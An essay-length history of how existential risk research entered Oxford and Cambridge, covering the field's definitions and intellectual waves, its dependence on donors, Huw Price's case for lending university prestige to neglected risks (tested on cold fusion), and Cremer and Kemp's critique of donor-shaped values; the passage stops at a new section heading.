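# How existential risk research gained a place in universities and what that cost it

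## What existential risk research is and what a new field needs from a university

Existential risk research is the academic study of threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. These include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, advanced artificial intelligence, asteroid impacts and extreme climate change. Its researchers come from philosophy, physics, biology, computer science, law and other disciplines. The subject is new to universities. The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005 and closed in 2024, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened at Cambridge in 2012. Rich donors paid for both, and neither grew out of a department's ordinary teaching. Famous scientists publicly supported the subject, and the founders argued that it was too broad for any single discipline. People inside and outside the field still disagree about what it gave up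 under that arrangement.

### Two kinds of risk

An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A global catastrophic risk is a threat of death or severe harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity could recover. In *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh treat an existential catastrophe as a global catastrophe from which humanity cannot recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a global catastrophe on most definitions, but an existential one only if civilisation could never rebuild.

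In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) gives two reasons not to define existential catastrophe simply as human extinction. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the definition has to specify premature extinction. And some outcomes that humanity survives look about as bad. Survivors of a nuclear war might never rise above subsistence level. A totalitarian government might use technology to control the whole world permanently, or a ruined climate might permanently reduce the number of people Earth can support.

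Any definition that covers such cases must specify what humanity would lose, and specialists disagree about that. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, give the two main answers. Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher who founded the Oxford institute, wrote in 2002 of an outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed in 2015 to define it as the loss of a large fraction of expected value, meaning the total value of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Bostrom's definition excludes a world dictatorship that falls after a century, because it curtails nothing permanently. Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's, the dictators' takeover was itself the catastrophe because it made most of the good futures improbable, even though the dictatorship later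 fell.

Definitions of global catastrophic risk vary too, but mostly in how much harm they require. One requires the death of about a tenth of the world's people, or comparable damage; another requires only significant harm to a large part of humanity. People can use the term without holding any theory about the value of the far future, which may help explain its success with governments. In December 2022 the United States Congress ordered an official assessment of global catastrophic risk, and the order is now part of the U.S. Code.

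### From concerned scientists to a field

Stories about the end of the world are ancient, but most of them are religious and leave somebody alive. The idea that nature or human error might wipe out the species came late, and Beard and Torres give several reasons. Naturalists doubted that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier identified the bones of mammoths and mastodons, and they set humans apart from other animals until Darwin. Nearly all discussion of the end of the world was religious. Until the second half of the twentieth century, the slow cooling of the universe was the only mechanism that scientists agreed could kill everyone. Novelists took up the idea earlier. Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826) follows the survivor of a worldwide plague, Samuel Butler wrote about the danger from machines in 1863, and H. G. Wells described atomic weapons in 1914. Fiction kept the idea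 in circulation but favoured dramatic disasters over likely ones, a distortion that Bostrom later named the good-story bias.

After 1945 scientists took up the subject, nearly always one danger at a time. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and in 1947 gave it the Doomsday Clock, whose hands are set closer to midnight as the danger grows. Robert Hutchins, the president of the University of Chicago, supported the venture (Beard and Bronson, 2023, *A Brief History of Existential Risk*). Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others issued a manifesto on the hydrogen bomb in 1955. Two years later Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat began the Pugwash Conferences, which kept scientists on both sides of the Cold War talking and did background work for several arms control treaties. Rachel Carson wrote about pesticides,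 and the Club of Rome about the limits to growth. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues calculated that soot from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide, and Sagan published the warning in a popular magazine before their paper appeared in *Science*.

None of them needed a field of existential risk. Most already had chairs, prizes or readers, and they used their reputations in physics, biology or astronomy to get a hearing on other subjects. That was enough to raise an alarm, but it gave almost nobody the job of comparing dangers or training a successor. Martin Rees, a cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, did compare them in *Our Final Century* (2003), and put the odds of civilisation surviving the century at about even. Beard and Torres think the figure has little scientific value but credit it with drawing scholars and the public to the subject.

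Beard and Torres date the field proper from Bostrom's 2002 paper and divide its history up to 2020 into three waves: transhumanist, longtermist, and a third that studies global systems. They warn that the waves are not schools, that many people moved from one to another, and that none replaced the one before it. They are also participants in the field. Torres's work on who might choose to destroy the world belongs to the systems wave, so they have a stake in their criticism of the other two.

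Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to outgrow their biological limits. Bostrom combined it with a form of utilitarianism that counts every additional happy life as a gain, and in 2003 he estimated how many lives the future could hold. If the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own, holds 10¹³ stars and each can support 10¹⁰ people, then 10²³ people could live there in every century. On that reckoning, anything that stops humanity from getting there is a greater loss than all the wars in history. Bostrom concluded that altruists should maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster.

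Researchers in the transhumanist wave, like the concerned scientists before them, traced each danger from its cause to the catastrophe. They added the doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie defended at length. It assumes that a person alive today is a random draw from everyone who will ever live. Between 60 and 100 billion people have lived so far. If the final total is 200 billion, that person's place in the order is unremarkable. If it is 100 trillion, the person is among the first tenth of one per cent, which would be surprising. The argument's conclusion is that we should give the smaller total more credence than before and expect extinction sooner. Outsiders have mostly been sceptical. Beard and Torres think that most people, including academics, would find a field with such goals and assumptions absurd.

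Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund whatever does the most good, brought the field money and recruits. It took shape after 2009 around groups such as Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income, and at first it favoured relieving global poverty. Effective altruists rank causes by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and many came to accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. The argument for it relies on expected value. Sagan once estimated that 500 trillion people could yet live if humanity lasted another ten million years on Earth, so lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth 500 million lives on average. Critics think a theory is refuted if it ranks so small a change in probability above people who are dying now. The objection did not slow recruitment,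 and Beard and Torres estimate that by 2020 a large portion of the field's scholars, and maybe a significant majority, were effective altruists with longtermist convictions.

The systems wave came from researchers in disaster studies, earth science and public policy who doubted that a catastrophe usually has one cause. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas, scholars of disaster law at Copenhagen, distinguished the hazard (say, a volcanic eruption) from the vulnerability (harvests that fail worldwide) and the exposure that connects them (weaker sunlight). They pointed out that a small shock could make a fragile enough society collapse. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher, complained that the field preferred "sexy" risks, which are sudden, technological and clearly part of some discipline. Slow, untidy risks such as soil erosion don't fit the way research centres are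 organised or funded.

### What a university place consists of

George Combe's failure to get a university post shows the value of having one. Combe promoted phrenology, the reading of character from the bumps on a person's skull, in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, and local anatomists tried to keep it from being accepted as science. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) describes their success in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*. Edinburgh University denied Combe its chair of logic. The Edinburgh School of Arts would not let phrenologists use its lecture halls, the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely admitted their questions for debate, and Combe could not form a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Psychologists still adopted some phrenological ideas, but they did not accept Combe into their field.

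Gieryn calls what the anatomists did boundary-work, meaning the ways scientists distinguish science from what they regard as non-science. They do it to expand into other people's territory, as the physicist John Tyndall did when he disputed the clergy's authority over nature in Victorian Britain, and to keep rivals out, as in Edinburgh. They also do it to protect their independence. In 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences argued that university research was quite separate from the technology the Soviet Union was acquiring, and that the government should therefore leave it free of secrecy rules. The descriptions of science they give need not be consistent. Tyndall presented science as factual and useful when arguing against the clergy, but as pure and theoretical when arguing against engineers. If Gieryn is right, a new field cannot secure its place by meeting a fixed standard,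 because established scientists can redraw the boundary.

Existential risk researchers have also set boundaries for their field. In *Apocalypse Soon*, a 2014 New Republic report on the two British centres, Bostrom described the transhumanists of the early internet mailing lists as "mainly crackpots" and worried that serious researchers would stay away for fear of the association. He thought a university with a more marginal reputation than Oxford's might have been less confident about funding such work.

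A new field now needs much the same things that Combe lacked. It needs a host faculty or department to sign contracts, approve appointments and answer for its research centre's conduct, because a centre usually cannot employ anyone itself. It needs paid posts, so that people can work on the subject for a living. It needs doctoral students, who will carry the subject to other universities, but only an institution with degree-awarding powers can admit them, and only staff with enough years left on their contracts can supervise them to completion. It needs referees for peer review, in which other specialists judge papers and grant proposals, and a young field must borrow them from disciplines whose standards it may not share. It also needs the right to use the university's name. A minister or journalist who sees "Oxford" on a letterhead will tend to assume that somebody competent has checked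 the work, although the university has usually checked only the people and the budget.

How long a centre keeps any of this depends on how the university pays for it. Universities pay permanent academics out of general income, chiefly fees and public grants, and go on paying them when a project ends. They pay most contract researchers from a grant or gift with an end date, and when that money runs out the job ends without anyone having to decide to abolish it. In 2024–25, 64 per cent of research-only staff were on fixed-term contracts, while 94 per cent of academics who both taught and researched had open-ended ones, according to Times Higher Education's *UK academia risks becoming a two-tier workforce*. Research Professional News reported a University and College Union finding that 88 per cent of research-only employees at Oxford did not have permanent contracts. The university's spokesperson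 cited short-term external funding.

A centre that relies on gifts is therefore in the same position as most contract research, and its insecurity need not be a sign of disfavour. But a centre for a new subject often lacks the permanent posts that, in a chemistry laboratory, outlast any one grant. If such a centre employs eighteen researchers on three-year contracts, it must find money for six posts in an average year to stay the same size. A donor who loses interest, or a faculty that declines to issue new contracts, can empty it within three years without dismissing anybody. In 2014 the Oxford and Cambridge centres both relied on donations from individuals, according to The New Republic.

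### How intellectual movements succeed

Gieryn's anatomists show how insiders keep a subject out, and in 2005 the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross asked how outsiders get in. They studied "scientific/intellectual movements", groups that pursue a programme of research together despite resistance from colleagues, and drew four propositions from past cases. A movement is more likely to arise when high-status intellectuals are unhappy with the main tendencies of the day. It is more likely to succeed when conditions give it access to resources such as funding, jobs and prestige, and when it has more places, such as laboratories, conferences and departments, where members can meet possible recruits. Its success also depends on members framing their ideas in ways that appeal to people already working in the fields concerned.

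In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser asked Frickel who might use the theory. Frickel replied that the most obvious users were academics who wanted to change the direction of their field, and that ideas succeed when their champions organise support for them. He added that even in climate science good data had not been enough, because the deniers had organised first. Muehlhauser was at that time running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies dangers from artificial intelligence in Berkeley, California. So at least one leading figure in existential risk was reading the sociology of new fields, apparently with a practical interest.

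*Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a philosopher's post on the blog Understanding Society, objects that Frickel and Gross list favourable conditions but explain little about how those conditions work, so "general theory" promises too much. The objection is fair. Their propositions are more useful for deciding what to look for in a case than for explaining what caused what.

Resources come from patrons, who pay for research and can stop paying. A patron may be a donor, a foundation, a company, a government agency or a military service. By paying for posts and conferences, patrons also create many of the places where a movement recruits. They can affect research through steering or selection, which are hard to tell apart from outside. Steering means that a patron's money leads researchers to work on something they would not otherwise have chosen. Selection means that a patron chooses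 researchers who already want to do the work it values. These researchers can truthfully deny taking orders, but selection may still shift the field as much as steering would.

Elite endorsement is public support from people or institutions that earned their standing outside the field. The idea is looser than Frickel and Gross's, which concerned eminent intellectuals with a grievance against prevailing thought. A cosmologist who publicly supports research on engineered viruses may have no quarrel with either cosmology or virology. Such support may well impress journalists and vice-chancellors more than it impresses virologists.

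Interdisciplinary framing means presenting a subject as one that no single discipline can handle and that therefore needs its own centre. Frickel and Gross expected ideas to spread when they matched the concerns of people in an existing field, so an argument that no existing field is adequate may appeal to a donor but not to the university's philosophers and physicists.

### Two older cases

Two other subjects, SETI and climate science, entered science with unusual patrons and well-known supporters. SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, looks mostly for artificial radio or light signals. It began in 1960, when the astronomer Frank Drake turned a radio telescope in Green Bank, West Virginia, towards two nearby stars. Climate science goes back further, to the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius, who, as Beard and Bronson recount, first worked out in 1896 how carbon dioxide from industry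 could warm the planet. Nobody measured the gas continuously until the late 1950s, when Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography began doing so from a mountainside in Hawaii.

| Field | Founding date | First patrons | Main endorsers | First institutional home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk research | 2005 (Oxford); 2012 (Cambridge) | James Martin, computer scientist and futurologist (Oxford); Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype (Cambridge) | Martin Rees; the physicist Stephen Hawking; the entrepreneur Elon Musk | Oxford's philosophy faculty; University of Cambridge |
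| SETI | 1960 | US National Science Foundation, through the observatory's budget | The physicist Philip Morrison; the astronomer Otto Struve; later Carl Sagan | National Radio Astronomy Observatory, Green Bank |
| Early climate science | 1956–58 | US Office of Naval Research, Atomic Energy Commission and Weather Bureau | The oceanographer Roger Revelle; the meteorologist Harry Wexler | Scripps Institution of Oceanography, University of California |

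The comparison is fair because the three looked alike at the start. Each dealt with a question that crossed disciplines, and each began with a handful of people who depended on money from outside a university's ordinary budget. But Drake and Keeling had recognised disciplines, radio astronomy and geochemistry, and worked in institutions that existed for other purposes. Existential risk researchers began with their own centres and no common discipline.

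The fields differ more in their evidence. Keeling's measurements rose from year to year, and anyone with a good enough instrument could check them. SETI has detected nothing, but its searches still count as observations, because astronomers can state which stars they listened to, on which frequencies, and how strong a signal they would have noticed. Existential risk researchers have no such observations of human extinction, because nobody would survive to make them. Greaves points out that even where people would live on, as in a world dictatorship, they could not be sure that the loss was permanent. Lesser disasters do leave records, and a buried crater in Mexico helped to convince geologists around 1990 that global catastrophes had happened before, but Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh concede that there can be little data and little opportunity to learn from the past. Referees must therefore judge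 arguments and models that no measurement will settle in time. Outsiders can use measurements to catch claims that a patron or a celebrity has inflated, and existential risk research has the least of that protection.

There are three views of what the field gave up for its place in universities. One is that the prestige of a university let researchers study important questions that universities had neglected for fear of ridicule. Critics of the funding say donors set the agenda by choosing which dangers to fund research on and who would study them. Others, including some who worked at the Oxford institute, blame the university itself, whose rules and hierarchy they consider a heavier burden than any donor's wishes.

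## The view that borrowed prestige rescued neglected questions

Huw Price, who held the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy at Cambridge, has made the fullest case that existential risk needed a famous university behind it. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) recalls a conversation with Martin Rees in spring 2012, while they and others were planning the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Price remarked that people regarded some of the topics as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said the project mattered for that very reason, since serious risks might be going unexamined only because of their reputation. From then on they thought of the centre as a "reputational counterweight". They would use Cambridge's name, and the names of distinguished supporters, to move neglected subjects away from the fringe, so that researchers could find out which ones deserved attention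 and which they could safely drop.

The University of Cambridge has been equally frank. Its page for donors, *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*, says the centre aims to steer a small part of Cambridge's intellectual resources, and of its scientific reputation, towards human survival.

### From a shared taxi to a research centre

In the summer of 2011 Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, who thought an accident with artificial intelligence was as likely to kill him as cancer or heart disease. Price, who was not an AI specialist, took the claim seriously largely because of who was making it. In *Cambridge Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay on CSER's website, he admits that it would have struck him less coming from the driver. Back in Cambridge he introduced Tallinn to Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, and the three agreed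 to found a centre.

The University of Cambridge announced the plan in November 2012. Price conceded in the announcement that some of the ideas sounded like science fiction, but argued that if the risks were real, leaving them outside "serious" investigation for sociological reasons was a further danger. He asked what better place there was than Cambridge to give them "prominence and academic respectability". The centre then had no premises, researchers or long-term money.

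Tallinn's seed gift then paid for lectures, workshops, publicity and grant writing. The three founders all had other work, so in 2013 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a manager at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, began running the centre part-time, and some of Tallinn's money went to Oxford to cover his hours. He became executive director in October 2014. The Oxford institute was glad to help, partly because it expected a high-profile centre at Cambridge to improve the standing of the whole field. The new centre, which worried mainly about engineered viruses and intelligent machines, had its first home in Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH), which also provided logistical support.

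The founders also recruited a board of advisers that included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the geneticist George Church, the philosopher David Chalmers, the statistician David Spiegelhalter and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Spiegelhalter specialised in risk, but most of the others were known for work in other fields.

In January 2013 the Cambridge founders and the Oxford institute applied to the European Research Council for a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". The lead applicants included Price, Rees, Nick Bostrom and Partha Dasgupta, one of Britain's most eminent economists. Their reputations got the bid through the first two rounds, but it failed at the last, although the reviewers had ranked it highly. The applicants had always thought it unlikely to succeed because they were asking for a lot of money for something that was not a traditional discipline.

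In 2015 a private foundation, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, funded the project Managing Extreme Technological Risk, which employed five postdoctoral researchers. According to CSER, its first postdocs started that September, nearly three years after the centre's launch. In interviews the foundation later published, Ó hÉigeartaigh said that traditional funding bodies seldom support such wide-ranging work. The centre had used the grant as a core and added researchers, paid for by other funders, on synthetic biology, environmental tipping points and AI policy. He was speaking to the foundation's own interviewer, so one can discount the warmth of his thanks, but the order of events supports his account.

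The largest award came in December 2015. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, announced that the Leverhulme Trust, a long-established British research charity, would give £10 million over ten years for a Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Staff at CSER had developed the proposal. Price was to direct the new centre from Cambridge, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley, and it would create about ten postdoctoral posts. Its remit extended beyond catastrophe to autonomous weapons and the benefits of AI. The award is probably the best single piece of evidence for Price's view, because CSER had helped to win ten years of funding from a mainstream trust three months after its first researchers started work. But AI was also becoming fashionable. Musk had put $10 million into AI safety research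 that January, and the trust might have found an AI proposal from any strong university attractive.

CSER never became so secure. Templeton gave it a second grant, but in 2023, when the centre became part of a new Cambridge institute, it still relied on a donor for its director's five-year post. In *University of Cambridge*, the Future of Life Institute's summary of a $1 million grant, the centre says it could not have recruited a director without the money.

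### Reputation traps and the cost of a missed warning

Price's argument for a counterweight begins with what he calls a reputation trap, in which scientists think so badly of a subject that anyone who examines it with an open mind loses standing too. Fear of this keeps others away, and nobody listens to those who have already lost their standing, however good their evidence is. The original reason for rejecting the subject may have been sound, but nobody respectable rechecks it. Eventually scientists ignore new results because old failures have convinced them that the subject is pseudoscience.

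Price thinks such traps have some use, because most fringe ideas are wrong and ignoring them saves time. When scientists ignore a good idea, they usually accept it eventually. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren were ridiculed for proposing that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, and later won a Nobel prize for it. Patients waited longer than they should have for better treatment, but the delay was not a disaster. Ignoring a warning about a new route to a pandemic could be far more harmful, because scientists might not have time to change their minds slowly.

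Price draws here on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who holds that scientists, like everyone else, should consider what happens if they are wrong. They can raise an alarm about something harmless (a false positive) or dismiss a real danger (a false negative). Emergency doctors admit many patients with harmless chest pain to avoid sending home one who is having a heart attack. Criminal courts lean the other way and let some guilty people go, because convicting the innocent is worse. Price wants scientists to treat warnings of catastrophe the way emergency doctors treat chest pain.

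In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) notes that before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, killing seven people, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought the real figure was about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everybody, he suggests a standard at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, which he puts at one serious accident in about 10 million flights. He offers this as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. It is cruder than it looks, because the development of a technology has no obvious unit equivalent to a flight. If the limit were applied to each day, a risk of 1 in 10 million would add up to about 1 in 270 over a century.

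Suppose a biologist warns that a new technique has one chance in a million of killing all eight billion people alive, an expected loss of 8,000 lives. Rees told Templeton's interviewer that researchers would more than earn their keep if they cut the probability of such an event by one part in a thousand. A study that did this would save eight lives on average. If it cost £1 million, that would be £125,000 a life. A government that would pay £2 million to prevent one death should fund it, and should fund such studies as long as the probability of the catastrophe is at least about 1 in 16 million.

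Nobody can measure *p* for a danger that has never occurred. Price estimated it at somewhere between 0 and 10 per cent for AI and synthetic biology this century, a rough guess, as he called it, that he based mostly on talking to people who knew more. *r* is no better known. If a study removed only a millionth of the danger, the threshold would rise from 1 in 16 million to 1 in 16,000, and our biologist would not get the grant. The calculation also counts only the researchers' salaries as the cost of a false alarm. That is reasonable while they are only reading and modelling, but a false alarm that stopped vaccine research would also lead to deaths.

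Choosing what to fund is harder when there are many warnings. If a thousand people each bring one with a one-in-a-million chance of being true, every study passes the test on its own, but together the studies cost £1 billion. Somebody must still decide which to fund first, and because the probabilities are so small and uncertain, the decision may well depend on whose warning sounds most respectable.

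### Cold fusion as a test case

Price chose cold fusion as his test case. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that a table-top cell containing palladium and heavy water gave off more heat than any chemical process could explain. They concluded that atomic nuclei were fusing at close to room temperature. Many laboratories tried to repeat the result and failed, and most physicists have since treated cold fusion as an example of bad science, though a small community continued the research. Price thinks the case has the same structure as a neglected warning, because the world badly needs clean energy, investigating takes few resources, and wrongly dismissing a real source would do great harm. He proposed that any idea with such a large possible benefit deserves serious attention if it has a 5 per cent chance of being right.

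There is good evidence that the trap exists. In 2015 two senior Swedish physicists reported that a journal had refused to send their paper on cold fusion to referees. Carl Gotzmer, the chief scientist of a US Navy laboratory, said that people who had tried such work considered it a "career ender". But the risk to a researcher's reputation seems to depend on who the researcher is. Price published his first essay on cold fusion in December 2015, the month of the Leverhulme announcement, and still directed the new centre until 2021, an outcome that a postdoc on a three-year contract could hardly have counted on.

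The essay was about Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who had claimed in 2011 to have a cold fusion reactor that produced useful amounts of heat. Price was hopeful because Swedish and Italian physicists had twice tested the device and reported far more heat than a chemical reaction could produce, Rossi had obtained a US patent, and a one-megawatt version was on trial in Florida. He thought the whole field would probably soon be mainstream.

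The trial ended in spring 2016, and the expert appointed to validate it reported that the plant had produced many times the energy it used. Rossi's American backer, Industrial Heat, did not believe the report and declined to pay an $89 million success fee. Rossi sued, then dropped the case in a 2017 settlement. Price was not reassured by documents from the lawsuit or by a demonstration he attended in Stockholm that November. By 2019 he accepted that Rossi had not proved his claim, and wrote that there was evidence of dishonesty.

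Price had by then made bets with several critics. He would win if, within three years, either Rossi or a Californian company called Brillouin Energy produced evidence that made their claims more likely than not to be true. In March 2019 he gave up on Rossi but thought Brillouin had probably met the standard, because an experienced tester at the laboratory SRI International had reported positive results. Three physicists judged the bets that summer and found that neither company nor inventor had met it, though they were more sympathetic than some of his opponents to the idea that the field deserved a look.

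From about 2015, Google spent some $10 million on a search for cold fusion by researchers at several universities, who published their results in *Nature* in 2019. They found no sign of the claimed effects that they could not explain in ordinary ways. They thought continued scepticism was justified, but said the rejection of 1989 might still have been premature because they had not managed to create the conditions in which cold fusion was supposed to occur. The work also produced better instruments for measuring heat and new knowledge about metals that have absorbed a lot of hydrogen.

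Price was pleased that Google had thought the search worthwhile, and on that narrow point he seems to be right. The search was competent, cost a modest amount for a large company, and had useful by-products, but it did not settle the question. When a claim is loose about the conditions it requires, its supporters can answer any negative result by saying that the conditions were wrong. The cost of a false positive therefore includes every study done before people agree to stop, rather than the single study assumed in the calculation above.

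Cold fusion research gained standing largely because Google had searched for the effect, even though its team failed to find it. The European Union then awarded two grants for related work, worth about €9.7 million together, and its description of one cited Google's involvement. Gotzmer said that the paper in *Nature* had prompted his laboratory to begin a new round of experiments. Price argues emphatically that Google's reputation gave other groups cover.

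Price's own confidence grew too. By 2022 he thought the claims of Clean Planet, a Japanese company that reported large amounts of unexplained heat, were at least 80 per cent likely to be true, and he offered readers a diagram from the company's website as evidence. He had begun by asking people to pay attention to a 5 per cent chance. The failures of Rossi and Brillouin don't undermine that request, since most claims with a 5 per cent chance of being true are false, but his record of judging which ideas deserve to leave the trap is less encouraging.

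### Who chooses among the fringe ideas

A famous name helps a false claim as much as a true one. Prestige is needed only before the evidence is in, so whoever decides where to lend it has a good deal of power. At Cambridge, CSER's founders and their colleagues made that decision. In 2017 CSER held a workshop at Trinity College on risk and the culture of science, and invited several "mavericks", from nanotechnology risk, AI risk, geoengineering and cold fusion, to describe their experience. Cold fusion is not an extinction risk, and was apparently on the programme because Price had been following it since 2011. The Templeton grant also supported some of his work on it.

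People who agree that science is too hard on outsiders can still disagree about which outsiders to help. Some of Price's firmest critics on cold fusion came from Silicon Valley's rationalist community, a group devoted to improving its members' reasoning, which had worried about AI when few professors did. They accepted that an unlikely catastrophe or benefit can deserve attention, but they thought cold fusion was far less likely than 5 per cent. Price offered to introduce them to researchers in the field, but none accepted.

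Price answers the general objection by saying that giving an idea a hearing does not mean accepting it. According to the application to Templeton, researchers should consider a wide range of possibilities at first, many of which would turn out to be of negligible concern. Price also thinks the burden of proof falls on those who want to dismiss a catastrophic risk, because wrongly dismissing one would be much worse than wrongly taking one seriously. In his view, they would not be excused if nothing happened, just as a reckless driver is not excused by getting home without hitting anyone.

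Price advises sceptics who are choosing between fringe ideas to watch well-qualified people who are closer to the evidence. In 2004 the US Department of Energy asked eighteen reviewers about cold fusion, and a third of them found the evidence for nuclear reactions at least somewhat convincing. Price takes this as support for putting the field above his 5 per cent bar. But a third of reviewers being partly convinced does not mean the field has a one-in-three chance of being right. The advice is also biased, because scientists who look into a disreputable subject and find nothing tend to leave, so the people closest to it are mostly those who found it convincing. The people closest to the question of extinction from AI are selected in much the same way.

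Rees relied more on Cambridge's power to bring people together. He told Templeton's interviewer that a gathering of some of the world's best scientists could tell which scenarios were science fiction and which were real enough to worry about. He also said in the interview that scientists have a notoriously bad record of foreseeing things, and no special standing outside their own expertise. An expert panel may still do better than a single professor pursuing a personal interest, and it at least spreads the choice among more people.

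In 2015 Price asked whether scientists could avoid harmful reputation traps without letting in a flood of bad ideas, and said he was not sure. His later recommendations are mostly about manners. He says scientists should learn a simple maxim about high stakes, remember that they may be wrong, and stop using words such as "crank" and "pseudoscience", which insult a person without answering the argument. Such words are common in the boundary-work that Gieryn described. If scientists followed this advice, more outsiders would get a hearing, but a centre with five postdocs would still have to decide which ones to hear. Price is also willing to use stigma himself, and told the Templeton interviewer that irresponsible technology companies should face some.

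### What the centre counts as its results

The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk*, a page on the effects of its research, says CSER's work has led governments and AI companies worldwide to pay more attention to existential risk and to act against it. The page mentions *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on security threats that CSER wrote with the Oxford institute, OpenAI and others. It also credits CSER with creating an all-party group on future generations in the British Parliament, inspiring a campaign for a Future Generations Bill, advising new research centres and philanthropic funders, and changing international norms on what AI researchers publish.

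These are the university's own claims, and some are easier to accept than others. Anyone can look up the report and the parliamentary group, but a change in international norms has many possible causes, and AI companies had their own commercial reasons for publishing less. The university also lists a workshop on the ethics of climate change that Dasgupta, the chair of CSER's management board, organised with two pontifical academies at the Vatican. An economist of his standing could probably have arranged that without the centre, and may have brought it more prestige than he gained from it.

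None of this tests the claim that matters most to Price, that the counterweight made neglected subjects respectable. Extinction from AI certainly became a more respectable subject. By 2023, as Price observes, people were discussing it in the White House and at 10 Downing Street. But AI systems had improved enormously since 2012, and politicians could try them, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to Cambridge.

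Some stigma also remained. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday and dismissed such warnings as fearmongering. Price replied that the journal could not have the expertise to be so certain, and that the warnings came from leading scientists such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who had given the BBC's Reith Lectures. He was still answering a charge of disrepute by citing someone reputable. But Russell had made his name in artificial intelligence, so his opinion on the subject carries more weight than Hawking's did.

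## The view that donors set the agenda

Some of the sharpest critics of the field's donors worked in the centres those donors supported. Carla Zoe Cremer was a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp a researcher at CSER when they released the first public version of *Democratising Risk* in December 2021. The paper (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that one outlook dominates the study of existential risk, that few people outside the field share it, and that it appeals to the rich people who pay for the research. In a post about the paper, Cremer added that a few funders and their advisers could decide how the whole field developed, and that colleagues were afraid to offend them.

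### Values inside the definition

Cremer and Kemp call this outlook the techno-utopian approach. It combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism (Bostrom's form of utilitarianism) and strong longtermism, the view that in some situations the effects on the far future should decide what we do now. One of Bostrom's later estimates allowed for 10⁵⁸ happy simulated people in that future. According to these beliefs, anything that prevents such a future is a catastrophe.

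Bostrom's 2013 list of existential catastrophes includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. If people lived fairly and sustainably on Earth for a billion years without any major new technology, that would count as an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone next week. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put both outcomes in the same category, but they have only indirect evidence of how rare this outlook is. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and only some consequentialists are utilitarians. Nobody has surveyed the general public about the outlook as a whole.

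The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tried to avoid the problem by defining an existential risk as a threat to humanity's long-term potential, without specifying what that potential is. Humanity would first make itself safe and then settle the question in a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp reply that researchers cannot tell which risks threaten humanity's potential until they know what it is. They add that Ord's book *The Precipice* implies an answer anyway, since it is enthusiastic about settling space and treats a permanent return to life without farming as a catastrophe. They prefer Bostrom's definition in one respect, because readers can see the values in it and reject them.

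Such values can affect the advice researchers give. Ord considered AI the largest source of existential risk over the next hundred years, but recommended research on making advanced AI safe rather than delaying or stopping its development. Cremer and Kemp think people who did not regard technological maturity as the goal would have considered a moratorium more seriously. They want researchers to separate the study of how humanity might die out from the question of which futures would be good. In their view, the study of extinction can be a science, while the question of good futures needs public debate, including citizens' assemblies.

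A reader of Cremer's post objected that much more modest values lead to similar priorities. Suppose someone wants eight billion ordinary people to go on living on Earth for 100,000 years, and counts each future person as one per cent of a living one. If people live for 80 years, 10 trillion will live in that period, and together they count for as much as 100 billion people alive today, more than twelve times the present population. This person would also want to spend heavily on preventing extinction. The objection works well for extinction, but not for technological stagnation, which counts as a catastrophe only for people who already hold something like Bostrom's values.

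### What the donation figures show

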